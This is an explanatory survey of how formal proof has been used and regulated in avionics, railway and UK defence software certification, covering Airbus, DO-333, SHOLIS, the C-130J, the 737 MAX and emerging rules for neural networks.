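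In 2018 Brahmi and colleagues acknowledged that the company had not met the goal. They had no definite productivity measurements from the two medium-sized projects using the process, but were "very confident" of a 50% gain.

*Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020), a set of slides, is the best later evidence. It covers two years of use by about 60 developers on three new products. Of 3,315 C functions, the developers proved 98.5% and tested the rest. They had to write loop invariants for 336 functions and finish some proofs interactively for 75. Unit proof does not cover the products' 230 assembly routines, so the developers proved about 92% of the C functions and assembly routines combined.

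| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20% less time than testing, for one kind of function | Estimate from a trial | Randimbivololona and colleagues, 1999 |
| About one person-month saved on each later release, at Dassault | Estimate from experimental use | Moy and Ledinot, 2013 |
| 75% lower cost of design and unit verification | Goal, not met in 2018 | Brahmi and colleagues, 2018 |
| 50% productivity gain in the same work | Forecast | Brahmi and colleagues, 2018 |
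| 98.5% of C functions proved | Result on three products | Brahmi and colleagues, 2020 |

The 98.5% is strong evidence that ordinary developers, with 12 days of training and specialists on call, can prove most of the C code in new avionics software. It is much weaker evidence about cost. In the slides, Airbus assesses its own projects and reports that they kept to their schedules and had the expected benefits, but it gives no cost figure and doesn't appear to have published one since.

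The slides also mention side effects. Developers sometimes split the software into too many small functions, which would make the proofs easier and raise the count of proved functions. Some wrote the code before the contract, which weakens the evidence if they copied the contract from the code.

The authority accepted the plans for the new process, and Airbus has made it mandatory for all new avionics software developed in-house. By 2020, developers used unit tests as a fallback for code they couldn't prove. Airbus would probably not have made the process mandatory if proof cost more than testing, so the decision is some evidence of a saving, though there is no published figure. The requirement is Airbus's own, and competitors can still certify the same kind of software with unit tests.

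## DO-178C and its formal-methods supplement

Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept its proofs on the A380, and other companies that wanted the same credit had no written criteria to follow. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, quotes a user's complaint: "There is no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project." The user wanted the standard to explain how to deal with formal methods when a project used them, not to recommend them.

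RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that jointly publish the standard, began revising it in March 2005 and gave the complaints to a subgroup. Joyce, a consultant in the subgroup, lists about 25 members from Airbus, Dassault, Rockwell Collins (an American avionics maker), NASA, Onera, several tool vendors, the FAA and EASA. People who wanted credit for proofs therefore wrote the guidance with the regulators who would have to grant it. The guidance came out in December 2011 as DO-333 (ED-216 in Europe), alongside the new standard, DO-178C.

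The pressure for the supplement came mostly from companies that already had an interest in proof. Joyce also mentions growing concern about the limits of testing as aircraft software became more complex, and the money suppliers and vendors had already spent on research. Neither authority appears to have wanted to make proof compulsory.

### What the supplement asks for

DO-178C sets objectives that the developer must satisfy, such as "the source code complies with the low-level requirements". The table shows how many objectives apply at each assurance level and how many of those require a check by someone other than the author.

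| Assurance level | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 71 | 69 | 62 | 26 | 0 |
| Objectives that need an independent check | 30 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

DO-333 follows DO-178C almost paragraph by paragraph and changes the guidance only where using formal analysis as evidence requires it. Developers may use proof for one verification objective or for most of them, and those who don't use formal analysis can ignore the supplement.

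For requirements, design and source code, the change is small. The standard already allowed "analysis" there, and a proof is one kind of analysis. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, describe the draft as members of the subgroup, two of whom chaired it. They count a method as formal only if it carries out a formal analysis on a formal model, meaning a description whose notation has an exact mathematical meaning. A program can itself be the model if its language has such a meaning. The developer then has to show three things:

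- The notation really is precise and unambiguous.
- The analysis is sound, so it never reports that a property holds when it may not.
- Every assumption has a justification, including those about the target computer and the range of the data.

The soundness requirement rules out some useful tools, such as a search that covers only the first hundred cycles of an interlocking, but it allows tools that give false alarms. Joyce was unsure what a developer should give an authority as objective evidence of soundness. The subgroup left this open so that the supplement would suit every kind of formal method.

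A simplified model can also lead a tool to prove something false about the real system. In Joyce's example, input x switches the power on and input z switches it off, and an engineer wants to leave out a third input, y, which can also switch the power on. If the engineer deletes y, a tool will prove that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false because y could still switch it on. A model that lets the power come on at any moment supports fewer conclusions, but all of them are true of the real system. DO-333 calls this a conservative representation and requires one whenever an engineer translates an informal requirement into a formal notation. A person has to review the translation, and Brown and colleagues warn that this becomes difficult if the two versions differ too much.

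### Four checks in place of structural coverage

A developer who replaces tests with proof can't measure structural coverage but still has to find the gaps it would have exposed. DO-333 replaces that measurement with four activities.

Take an invented function that decides whether to push an aircraft's nose down. It reads the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) in tenths of a degree, and it knows whether the flaps are retracted and whether the autopilot is on. The designers have written three cases:

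1. Autopilot on: return "no".
2. Autopilot off, flaps retracted, angle above 120: return "yes".
3. Autopilot off, flaps retracted, angle 120 or less: return "no".

To cover every requirement, the tool must prove each of the three cases for all inputs, and the developer must verify every assumption behind the proofs. Suppose the code multiplies the angle by 30 to compare it with a limit in finer units, and stores the result in a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767. An angle of 900 gives 27,000 and fits, but 1,100 would give 33,000 and overflow. The proof therefore assumes that the angle lies between −900 and 900, and the developer must show that the code reading the sensor guarantees this.

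The developer must check that the requirements are complete, meaning that the cases cover all inputs and specify every output. The tool looks for a combination that no case covers and finds one: autopilot off, flaps extended. A programmer could have forgotten the flaps and written "return yes if the autopilot is off and the angle is above 120". That code satisfies all three cases, yet it would push the nose down with the flaps out, perhaps close to the ground. The designers add a fourth case that returns "no" whenever the autopilot is off and the flaps are extended, and the proof of the faulty code now fails. Brown and colleagues write that a developer who can't demonstrate completeness must go back to structural coverage.

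Analyzing which data the function reads and writes can reveal unintended data flow. Suppose a programmer, while debugging, also made the function save the angle in a variable that the cockpit display reads. The four cases cover only the returned answer, so all four proofs still succeed. The data-flow analysis exposes the extra variable because the design doesn't list it.

DO-333 requires a review or a non-formal analysis to find extraneous code. For example, lines that run only if an angle is both above 120 and below 100 will never run, so they can't make a proof fail. Moy and Ledinot explain that any formal tool practical enough to use would miss some extraneous code, and DO-178C doesn't accept such a tool.

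Like structural coverage, the four activities can't find a requirement that nobody thought of, such as a need to consider airspeed.

The subgroup also concluded that a developer could practically establish coverage of a component by proof or by tests, but not by a mixture of the two. If a developer proves half of a component's requirements and tests the rest, the conventional measure applies. Joyce worried that such a developer might end up doing almost as much testing as before. The restriction favours companies that can prove nearly everything in a component, as Airbus can for its C functions.

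### From source code to the computer on board

Brown and colleagues state that testing "will always remain mandatory" and will be the main way to verify the executable code. Proof can replace tests of particular properties, such as the longest running time, and tests of compliance with particular requirements. The remaining tests include those of the assembled program on the flight hardware, which Airbus also kept.

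DO-333 also turns the compiler question that Airbus had faced into an objective, "property preservation". There are several ways to meet it:

- Engineers can trace the compiled code back to the source, helped by coding rules and compiler settings that keep the two similar. This is the usual route.
- They can qualify the compiler, which Moy and Ledinot describe as rare because of the effort.
- They can use a verified compiler such as CompCert. It can also pay for itself in speed, since according to Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025), in *Software is Infrastructure*, it cut the worst-case running time of some Airbus software by 12%.
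- They can make the compiled program check its own contracts during the integration tests. Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, proposes this for SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. If the compiler had distorted a function, a contract already proved for the source would very probably fail. The engineers then run the tests again without the contracts and compare the outputs.

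Moy's proposal takes little effort, but it depends on the integration tests reaching the distorted code, so it brings back some of the uncertainty that the proof removed.

Companies were still asking basic questions about this part of DO-333 nine years after it came out. For example, someone in industry wanted to know why the supplement adds objectives for checking the use of formal methods to every table where a developer can use them, except the table on testing the executable code. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) answers that question.

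A proof doesn't change what the developer must show about the executable code, which still has to comply with its requirements and cope with abnormal inputs. The supplement instead adds objectives to the table that covers how well the developer carried out the verification. One of them, FM-10, applies whenever a developer formally verifies executable code against its high-level or low-level requirements. A developer can therefore claim credit for formally verifying executable code, but has to justify the method as well as the result. This interpretation comes from a paper by a user group that RTCA and EUROCAE set up, whose papers are not official policy of any authority. An applicant can cite the paper in a discussion, but an authority is free to disagree.

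### Qualifying the prover

DO-330, also from 2011, sets out how to qualify a tool such as a prover. It defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The level required depends on the software's assurance level and on what the tool could do wrong.

| What the tool does | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
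| Checks the software, and the developer also drops some other activity because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that searches code for overflows in place of a human reader belongs in the bottom row. If the developer then removes the protective code that would have caught an overflow in flight, the tool moves up a row. At TQL-5 the developer mainly has to show that the tool does what the project needs, much as Airbus did for Caveat. TQL-4 adds requirements on how the tool itself was developed, which are hard to meet for a university prover whose developers kept no records of that work. Qualification applies to a single project, so the next one has to make the case again, though it can reuse much of the evidence.

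NASA found that formal tools had rarely gone through this process. With encouragement from the FAA, it paid for two studies between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* presents one of them, in which Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa listed the obstacles for existing tools and simulated the qualification of a model checker called Kind 2. They also looked into having the model checker write out its reasoning as a "proof certificate" for a much simpler program to check, so that the developer could qualify the simpler program instead. RATP's proof tools use a similar arrangement. NASA gave the other study to Kestrel Technology, with Honeywell as a subcontractor.

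*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker of the same name, still ranks tool qualification as the most significant gap between the tool and certification. Closing it would take long engagement with the authorities and possibly a company able to maintain one qualified version for the decades an aircraft stays in service. A research group can't easily promise that, whereas the CEA supported Airbus's tools.

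### What Rockwell Collins found

DO-333 contains objectives but few worked examples, so in 2012 NASA commissioned a study from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to show applicants and authorities what the evidence might look like. Cofer and Miller, both at Rockwell Collins, wrote the resulting case studies, one for each family of formal verification. Their example is a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's motion with what the pilot has selected and computes steering commands to eliminate the difference. Each study shows which of DO-178C's verification objectives its evidence could satisfy, but no authority ruled on that evidence.

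Rockwell Collins had better evidence from its own products about finding errors. Miller's *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* reports two cases in which engineers automatically translated their design models into input for a model checker.

The FCS 5000 is a flight control system for business and regional jets. Its mode logic, which determines whether the aircraft is, for example, holding an altitude or following a course, had 36 modes and 488 transitions. Formal verification of an early version found 26 errors, 17 of them with the model checker. The product's engineers judged that reviews and tests could have missed 13 of those 17 and would probably have missed one more.

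The second product was software that decides which information appears on which cockpit screen, including after a screen fails. The team checked 563 properties and corrected 98 errors in early versions. The largest component had 1.5 × 10³⁷ reachable states, far more than any test campaign could cover. By the end, the developers were checking the properties themselves after every design change.

These numbers are good evidence that model checking finds errors early. They are weaker evidence of safety in service, since both teams were working on unfinished designs and later testing would have caught some of the same errors. Only the engineers' judgement on the 17 accounts for this, and it is an opinion. The company used the tools to get the design right sooner, which did not require DO-333 and is useful whether or not an authority gives certification credit.

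Miller's figures also show that the work needed for proof can fall quickly. In 1993 and 1994, Rockwell Collins and the research institute SRI verified instructions of the AAMP5 processor, taking about 308 hours for each. On the next processor, which was simpler and designed with proof in mind, each instruction took about 38 hours. Much of the difference came from reusing proofs and from having engineers write the formal specifications themselves. Miller concludes that a first experiment is a poor guide to how much work formal verification takes.

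The same company has used a formal proof as the main evidence for a security certificate. Its AAMP7G processor, which keeps data of different secrecy levels apart, met the requirements of EAL7 in 2005. EAL7 is the top grade of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, and unlike any aviation level, it requires formal evidence. The evaluators reran the proof on their own copy of the prover.

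### Who has claimed credit

If the lack of written criteria had been the main obstacle, the use of proof for certification credit should have grown after 2011. Moy, who manages the SPARK product at the tool company AdaCore, wrote in February 2017 that no avionics certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333. AdaCore sells proof tools and would have good reason to name a customer that had, so this is fairly strong evidence that uptake was low at that point.

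No public count of DO-333 projects appears to exist. Airbus is the clearest case, since the authority accepted its plans for a development process built around proof. Most of the other evidence is lists of companies that use formal verification, which doesn't show that they claimed certification credit for it. Dassault's proofs were experimental and substituted for human analysis, and Rockwell Collins used model checking to debug designs. There are probably more projects than are publicly known, because applicants discuss their certification plans with the authority in private. Miller similarly points out that industry doesn't share the research community's need to publicise its use of formal methods.

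Moy blamed the low uptake on a lack of consensus about how to apply the supplement. To address this for SPARK, AdaCore worked out which objectives a SPARK proof satisfies and discussed the process with the FAA and EASA. In this process, developers write the low-level requirements as contracts, which makes them precise, consistent and verifiable. The tool then proves that the source code complies with them, and the four activities and property preservation allow the developer to drop unit tests. Moy reported that both authorities looked favourably on applicants who used such methods. If that is right, the authorities' attitude was no longer the main problem by 2017, although an individual certification specialist may still never have seen a proof.

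A lack of skills is a further obstacle. Bernardi and colleagues, drawing on nearly a decade of teaching formal methods, say that the vast majority of students don't see why a mathematical approach deserves any attention. Miller found it easier to teach the tools to a product's developers than to teach the product to proof experts, so a company can't simply hire a few mathematicians. According to the ESBMC survey, linking each proof to a requirement in a form that an auditor will accept also still takes considerable expert effort.

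A company with one small program has to train its engineers, qualify a tool and explain the method to its authority before it can drop some unit tests that it already knows how to write. Airbus could spread the same costs over several aircraft and decades of maintenance. The supplement made the outcome more predictable for companies already willing to make that investment, but it gave others no new reason to make it.

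### Correct software, wrong requirements

DO-178C takes the system requirements, including the safety requirements, as given. The aircraft-level safety assessment is supposed to establish whether they are the right ones, and errors in that assessment contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the pilot was flying by hand. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, found in its 2019 final report on the first crash that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high after a faulty calibration. MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

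The KNKT found that Boeing's reliance on one sensor had met all certification requirements, because of wrong assumptions about how pilots would react and an incomplete review of what they would see and hear in the cockpit. It did not trace the crash to a coding error. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below catastrophic. Boeing had tested the stabiliser movement in a simulator, but not the sensor failure that caused it, which also set off several other warnings on the accident flights. The FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic condition, so this rule did not exclude a single-sensor design when the condition was rated "major".

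The invented function earlier in this section has the same three conditions as MCAS, and formal verification would not have protected it from a faulty sensor reading. If the true angle is 5 degrees and the sensor reports 26, the reading is well inside the assumed range of −90 to 90 degrees. The function returns "yes", as case 2 requires, and all four proofs hold. Tests against the same requirements would have passed too. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods can't ensure that the software requirements capture what the system needs to be safe.

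A proof at the level of the whole aircraft might have done better. An engineer who tried to prove that no single wrong sensor reading could move the stabiliser further than the pilots could counter would have failed at once and traced the problem to the sensor. But someone would first have had to write that property down, and nobody had a reason to because the assessment rated the malfunction as "major". Before the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed the requirements so that the function compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, and acts only once each time the angle rises too high.

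## The British defence standard that made formal methods compulsory

RATP could insist on formal methods for Line 14 because it was buying one particular system. The UK Ministry of Defence made them compulsory for all the safety-critical software in the equipment it bought, through Interim Defence Standard 00-55, dated 5 April 1991. Some form of the requirement lasted until 2005, when the ministry dropped it for new equipment.

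### The draft and its critics

According to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991), work on the standard began inside the ministry in the early 1980s. On 11 April 1989 an MP asked whether it would make formal methods mandatory. The reply, recorded in Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, was that the ministry had not yet issued the draft and that the consultation would settle how far the methods would be mandatory.

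The draft came out later that year and was controversial. The ministry wanted a formal specification, a formal design, and formal arguments connecting the specification to the design and the design to the code. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) reports that suppliers claimed this was unrealistic with the technology of the time. In *Testing* (1991), Ould compared the standard's testing requirements with what was then possible and challenged toolmakers to close the gap. Ould worked at Praxis, a British software company that later wrote software under the standard.

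*Formal Methods* reports that, in the wider debate, some supporters claimed formal methods completely solved the problems of safety-critical software and some opponents claimed they were of little or no use, though each side may have exaggerated what the other believed.

The ministry kept the compulsion in the interim standard. Bradley (1993), in *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*, writes that it "mandates the use of formal methods" in a large and influential industry. Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, lists its main demands:

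- a formal specification of the system's behaviour
- formal proof, for both the specification and the code
- static analysis of the flow of information, timing and memory use
- verification and validation by a fully independent team

Standard 00-55 dealt only with software. A companion, 00-56, covered the hazards of the whole system and the classification of its parts. According to *Safety Management* (1991), an article in the *Journal of Naval Engineering*, the ministry started work on 00-56 in early 1989 to put 00-55 in context.

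The full issue of 00-55 replaced the interim one on 1 August 1997. As its title indicates, the Ministry of Defence's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) covered "safety related" software, a wider class than the "safety critical" software of 1991. It also graded the requirements by safety integrity level (SIL). According to Escher Technologies, which sells verification tools, formal specification was mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, and semantic analysis, which works out mathematically what the code computes, was mandatory at SIL 4. At lower levels a supplier could omit some techniques by justifying the omission, much as under the railway standards.

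### SHOLIS

The Ship Helicopter Operating Limits Information System (SHOLIS) tells a ship's crew whether conditions are safe for a helicopter to take off or land. It compares sensor readings with stored limits for each type of helicopter and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis, a subcontractor, began writing the software in 1993. King and colleagues, three of whom worked at Praxis, believe that it was the first project completed under the 1991 version of the standard. If so, no project had been completed under the full requirement for about six years, which suggests that the ministry rarely applied it in full, although the slowness of defence projects and the secrecy of some could also explain the gap.

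The engineers converted more than 4,000 English requirements into a specification of about 300 pages, mostly in Z, a notation based on set theory and logic. They wrote the code in SPARK and carried out proofs on both the specification and the code.

An invented example shows what a proof about a Z specification can find. Let w be the wind speed and L the limit. The specification has an invariant:

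if w > L, then the alarm is on

It also has an operation for the "silence" button, which turns the alarm off and leaves w and L unchanged. The engineer has to prove that the button works whenever the crew might press it. After the operation the alarm is off, so the invariant can hold only if w ≤ L. The button therefore works only when there is no warning to silence, and the proof fails. The remedy is to weaken the invariant:

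if w > L, then the alarm is on or the crew has silenced it

The SHOLIS team found about four invariants that were too strong in this way. Other proofs exposed missing cases, such as increasing a value already at its maximum.

For the code, the SPARK tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations. About 3,100 concerned the software's functions and safety properties, and the other 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as overflows. The tools proved 6,800 automatically. Engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive tool and justified a few informally, for example where they had no formal description of a hardware device. They proved that the SIL 4 code met its specification and that none of the code, critical or not, could cause a run-time error.

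The length of the postconditions limited how much the team could prove. One procedure in the middle of the program had a 315-line postcondition. A complete postcondition for the main control loop would have been at least ten times longer, so the team proved only selected properties of the loop, such as the safety invariants.

The project took 19 person-years, and Praxis recorded the faults found in each phase. The table covers the phases meant to find faults. The percentages come from a 1999 conference paper by King and the same team, and the last column is the first divided by the second.

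| Phase | Share of all faults found | Share of all effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

Proof of the specification was by a wide margin the most efficient phase at finding faults. Coming first may have given it the easiest faults to find, although two teams had already reviewed the specification. While the provers worked, the independent team wrote system tests from the same document, with similar effort. The provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. The comparison is imperfect because the test writers' main job was to produce tests, but the gap is large. King and colleagues attribute it to how deeply a prover has to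 understand the text. In some cases the proof would have succeeded, but the engineer noticed while constructing it that the specification described the wrong behaviour.

The evidence for code proof is weaker. It mostly found subtle run-time errors that would have occurred only in unlikely circumstances, though it also revealed a path through the program that broke a safety invariant. A developer reproduced that fault on the test equipment by pressing a few buttons. Unit tests found faults in two critical calculations with fractions, which the SPARK proofs couldn't analyse precisely. But code proof came after much of the unit testing, and a check on a sample of the other faults the unit tests found showed that proof would have caught them too. Nobody analysed how serious the faults were, and 330 faults from one project is a small sample.

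SHOLIS also shows roughly how much work the requirement added. Praxis would have written the Z specification anyway, but it had proved nothing on most of its earlier projects with Z, so it probably did the proofs because of the standard. They took 6.5% of the project's effort, or about 1.2 person-years. That is a small share, but all four engineers who did the proofs had years of experience with formal methods, and a supplier without such people would have needed more effort. Praxis also kept its unit tests, so the proofs did not reduce unit testing. The customer inspected none of the proofs and relied on a separate team inside Praxis to check them.

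### The C-130J

The American manufacturer Lockheed developed the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, with its own money. About 80% of the core software for its mission computer is written in SPARK. According to Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK A successful contribution to the Lockheed C130-J Hercules II*, the Ministry of Defence chose to buy the aircraft part way through the software design and wanted extensive static analysis. To find out how to provide this, Lockheed approached British verification firms, one of which told it about SPARK.

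SPARK's simplest check follows the flow of data through a program. *Correctness By Construction* (Amey, 2002) gives a simplified version of a fault this check found. A function decides whether to ring a bell for a warning, a caution or an advisory message, but the programmer left out the caution case. For a caution, the function therefore returned whatever happened to be in memory. Most values in memory count as "true", which was the right answer, so the tests usually passed. A week of testing failed to explain the occasional wrong results. After the engineers converted the code to SPARK, the analysis located the fault in 20 minutes.

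Lockheed also needed civil certification at Level A, which requires demanding test coverage. Chapman reports that the company saved 80% of the budget it had set aside for that testing. He gives part of the credit to Lockheed's mature processes, its formal tables of requirements and its ability to generate tests from them. Lockheed used only basic flow analysis on this code until the tests were over, so the saving came before any proof. The 80% is therefore evidence that precise languages and early analysis save money, but it is little evidence either way on whether proof does. Chapman and Amey both worked for Praxis, which sold SPARK, but Lockheed's decision to use the same process on its next aircraft, the C-27J, supports their account.

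The British assessment followed. The ministry ordered it because the aircraft contained so many safety-critical software systems, as Granville and Harrison (1998) explain. Aerosystems International, a British company, analysed the code after its civil certification, and Amey summarises the findings:

- Static analysis found significant and potentially safety-critical errors in code that had passed at Level A.
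- SPARK code had a tenth of the remaining errors of ordinary Ada code, which had a tenth of those in C code.
- Level A and Level B code showed no statistically significant difference in remaining errors.
- Proving properties of the SPARK code cost less than weaker analysis of the other code.

The first finding matters most because it suggests that an extra requirement can catch errors that civil certification misses. The comparison between languages is less reliable. Amey gives no error counts, and different subcontractors wrote the systems using different methods, so the language may not explain the whole difference.

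Amey describes this work as certification to 00-55, but it can't have followed the process the standard set out. Subcontractors had written much of the code without a formal specification, and some of it in C. The ministry evidently accepted analysis of the finished code, presumably because the alternative was to ask an American company to rewrite it.

Late compliance causes its own problems. Chapman describes another, unnamed SIL 4 project whose developers chose SPARK to satisfy the regulations but planned to convert their code to SPARK only after testing it. Their design tool had generated code that broke SPARK's rules, so they had to change the program late. Progress slowed, the system failed to meet its requirements, and the project had to reconsider its scope.

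### A safety case in place of prescribed methods

The ministry replaced this approach with a new issue of 00-56, dated 17 December 2004. The new issue set goals instead of mandating specific processes, and suppliers had to justify their systems with a safety case, an explicit argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe (Hamilton, 2005, *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards*). The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 and kept it only for maintaining equipment already in service (Jolliffe, 2014, *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*).

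A safety case for a system like SHOLIS might start from the claim that the display never reports safe conditions when the wind is above the limit. The argument would divide the ways this could go wrong. The program might compare the numbers wrongly, the stored limit might be wrong, or a sensor might fail. The supplier would then offer evidence for each:

- For the comparison, a proof, a set of tests, or a record of the same software on other ships.
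- For the stored limits, a check against the results of flight trials.
- For the sensors, a comparison between two of them.

Under the 1991 standard, the supplier had to provide a proof for the comparison. Under the new approach, the supplier chooses the evidence and the ministry judges whether it is convincing. This is harder for both sides. For example, an official might overrate a service record without failures and accept too little evidence. Hamilton expected suppliers and buyers to need new skills.

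### Why the ministry changed course

The best-documented reason for the change is the difficulty of applying formal methods to equipment that already exists. Hamilton presents the new approach as more flexible, especially for systems with commercial off-the-shelf components. A supplier can't go back and develop such a component from a formal specification, and often can't see its source code. The ministry had met a similar difficulty with the C-130J, though there is no evidence that this purchase led to the change.

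Doubts about prescribing methods are partly documented. The ministry stopped prescribing them, but it is less clear whether it no longer believed they made software safer or just found them awkward in contracts.

Cost and a shortage of specialists are later explanations for the ministry's change of approach, and the ministry doesn't seem to have given either as a reason. The SHOLIS figures are evidence against the cost explanation, at least for an expert supplier. A shortage is more plausible, since King and colleagues thought that proof in Z required significant experience, but there is no count of firms that declined contracts because of it. The suppliers' complaints of 1989 don't settle the question either, because the ministry overruled them in 1991 and did not change its approach until 13 years later.

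The off-the-shelf explanation has the most support, and it implies a weakness in any proof requirement. The requirement works on suppliers who write new software for the buyer, but a buyer that prefers a finished product has to waive the requirement or do without the product.

### The return of 00-55

The ministry had expected the new 00-56 to include guidance on software, but Jolliffe reports that this "proved elusive" despite several attempts. The obsolete 00-55 remained one of the most downloaded defence standards, and Escher Technologies notes that suppliers often still used it. The ministry wanted clarity and consistency in its purchases, so it decided to reuse the number 00-55.

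The new version of 00-55, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2014), has a section on selecting and agreeing standards and an annex on adopting an open standard. "Programmable elements" includes hardware such as configurable chips as well as software. The ministry kept the goal-based approach in 00-56 alongside the new version. The latest issue of 00-55 dates from 28 July 2021. If a supplier and the ministry agree on a civil standard, the role of proof depends on that standard, and the civil aviation and railway standards both let a developer certify the most critical software without proof.

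## Neural networks under aviation and rail certification

The civil aviation and railway standards assume that people wrote the program to meet written requirements. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from training, a procedure that adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Regulators have mostly responded by keeping networks out of the most critical functions. No authority has yet offered to allow networks in those functions in return for proofs, so a developer who proves something about a network gains less than Airbus gained from its proofs.

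### Where the chain of requirements breaks

A hypothetical network that examines images from a camera on a train might have the high-level requirement to report any person on the track within 300 metres. In conventional development, engineers would break this down into low-level requirements precise enough to code from. Nobody knows how to do that for a person in heavy rain or half hidden by a signal post, which is why they would use a network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering can't readily solve.

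A neural network's closest equivalent to a low-level requirement is its list of weights. A reviewer can't tell from weight 4,012 being 0.0312 whether it helps the network find people. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing aviation's standard for machine learning, likewise says that the machine develops the low-level design and that nobody can trace that design directly to the function's purpose.

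Structural coverage also stops being informative. The program that runs a typical network multiplies, adds, and replaces negative sums with zero. One image will normally produce both negative and positive sums, so a single test can run every statement and take every decision both ways. That test would score 100% even on the Level A measure, whatever answer the network gave. Retraining the network on different images would change its behaviour without changing the code.

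Training data determine a neural network's behaviour, so much of the safety argument depends on them. CENELEC's EN 50716 lists several difficulties with this. The data must include enough cases that an unrepresented situation is unlikely in service. Machine learning is attractive because it generalises to cases nobody specified, but this also makes it hard to check that the network has learned the right function. A small change to an image can also change the output completely, because the network has learned correlations rather than causes.

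CENELEC adds that engineers cannot supplement network testing with static analysis. That was too pessimistic even in 2023, since researchers had been analysing small networks mathematically for at least six years.

According to CENELEC, building the untrained model, the training algorithm and the platform that runs the trained network is conventional software engineering. The existing standards can cover all of this, and only the learned behaviour falls outside them.

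### What "not recommended" permits on the railway

EN 50716's table of software architecture techniques lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4 and makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity. It gives the same ratings to backward recovery, which resets a program to an earlier saved state after a fault.

A supplier can use a "not recommended" technique such as a neural network, even at SIL 4, if it records its reasons. But no approved combination of techniques includes machine learning, so the assessor could refuse the network. The supplier would have to make the whole argument for the network, and CENELEC writes that no generally recognised good practice has emerged that the supplier could cite.

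A 2026 draft amendment, EN 50716:2023/prA1, leaves the standard's "not recommended" mark for AI unchanged. CENELEC describes the changes as broadly editorial and intends them to clear up misunderstandings. The amendment will state that the table containing the mark is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools, and will give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. A supplier could therefore use a learned tool to suggest test cases, for instance, without the mark counting against it, though the standard's ordinary rules on tools would still apply. CENELEC is not going further because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical fields are at an early stage.

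There seems to be no published case of an assessor accepting a neural network in a function at SIL 1 or above. The public work is research, such as safe.trAIn, a German project led by Siemens that looked for ways to argue that AI in driverless regional trains is safe.

### Aviation opens the lower levels

EASA published objectives for machine learning in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The levels describe how people and the AI divide the work. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, and at Level 2 it works in a team with people. Level 3, advanced automation, came later.

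These AI levels are separate from the software assurance levels A to E, and a Level 1 application can still be safety-critical. EASA also limits networks by assurance level, and at first will not accept any learned component containing an item at level A or B, or at the two strictest levels for air traffic control software. It will review the limit as it gains experience.

In place of low-level requirements, EASA asks for "learning assurance". The applicant has to:

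- define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the network is supposed to work
- set quality requirements for the data and keep separate sets for training, validation and testing
- give a quantified bound on how much worse the network may perform on new data
- verify that the trained network is stable over the whole operational design domain and robust in adverse conditions
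- show that later changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, haven't damaged the properties already verified

Formal verification can help most with stability, because that objective covers every input in the domain. EASA does not require proof of stability, so an applicant can offer other evidence.

The concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA began turning it into rules with NPA 2025-07, a proposal published on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The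 whole rulemaking task builds on the second issue of the concept paper, according to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It adds coverage of Level 3 and of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

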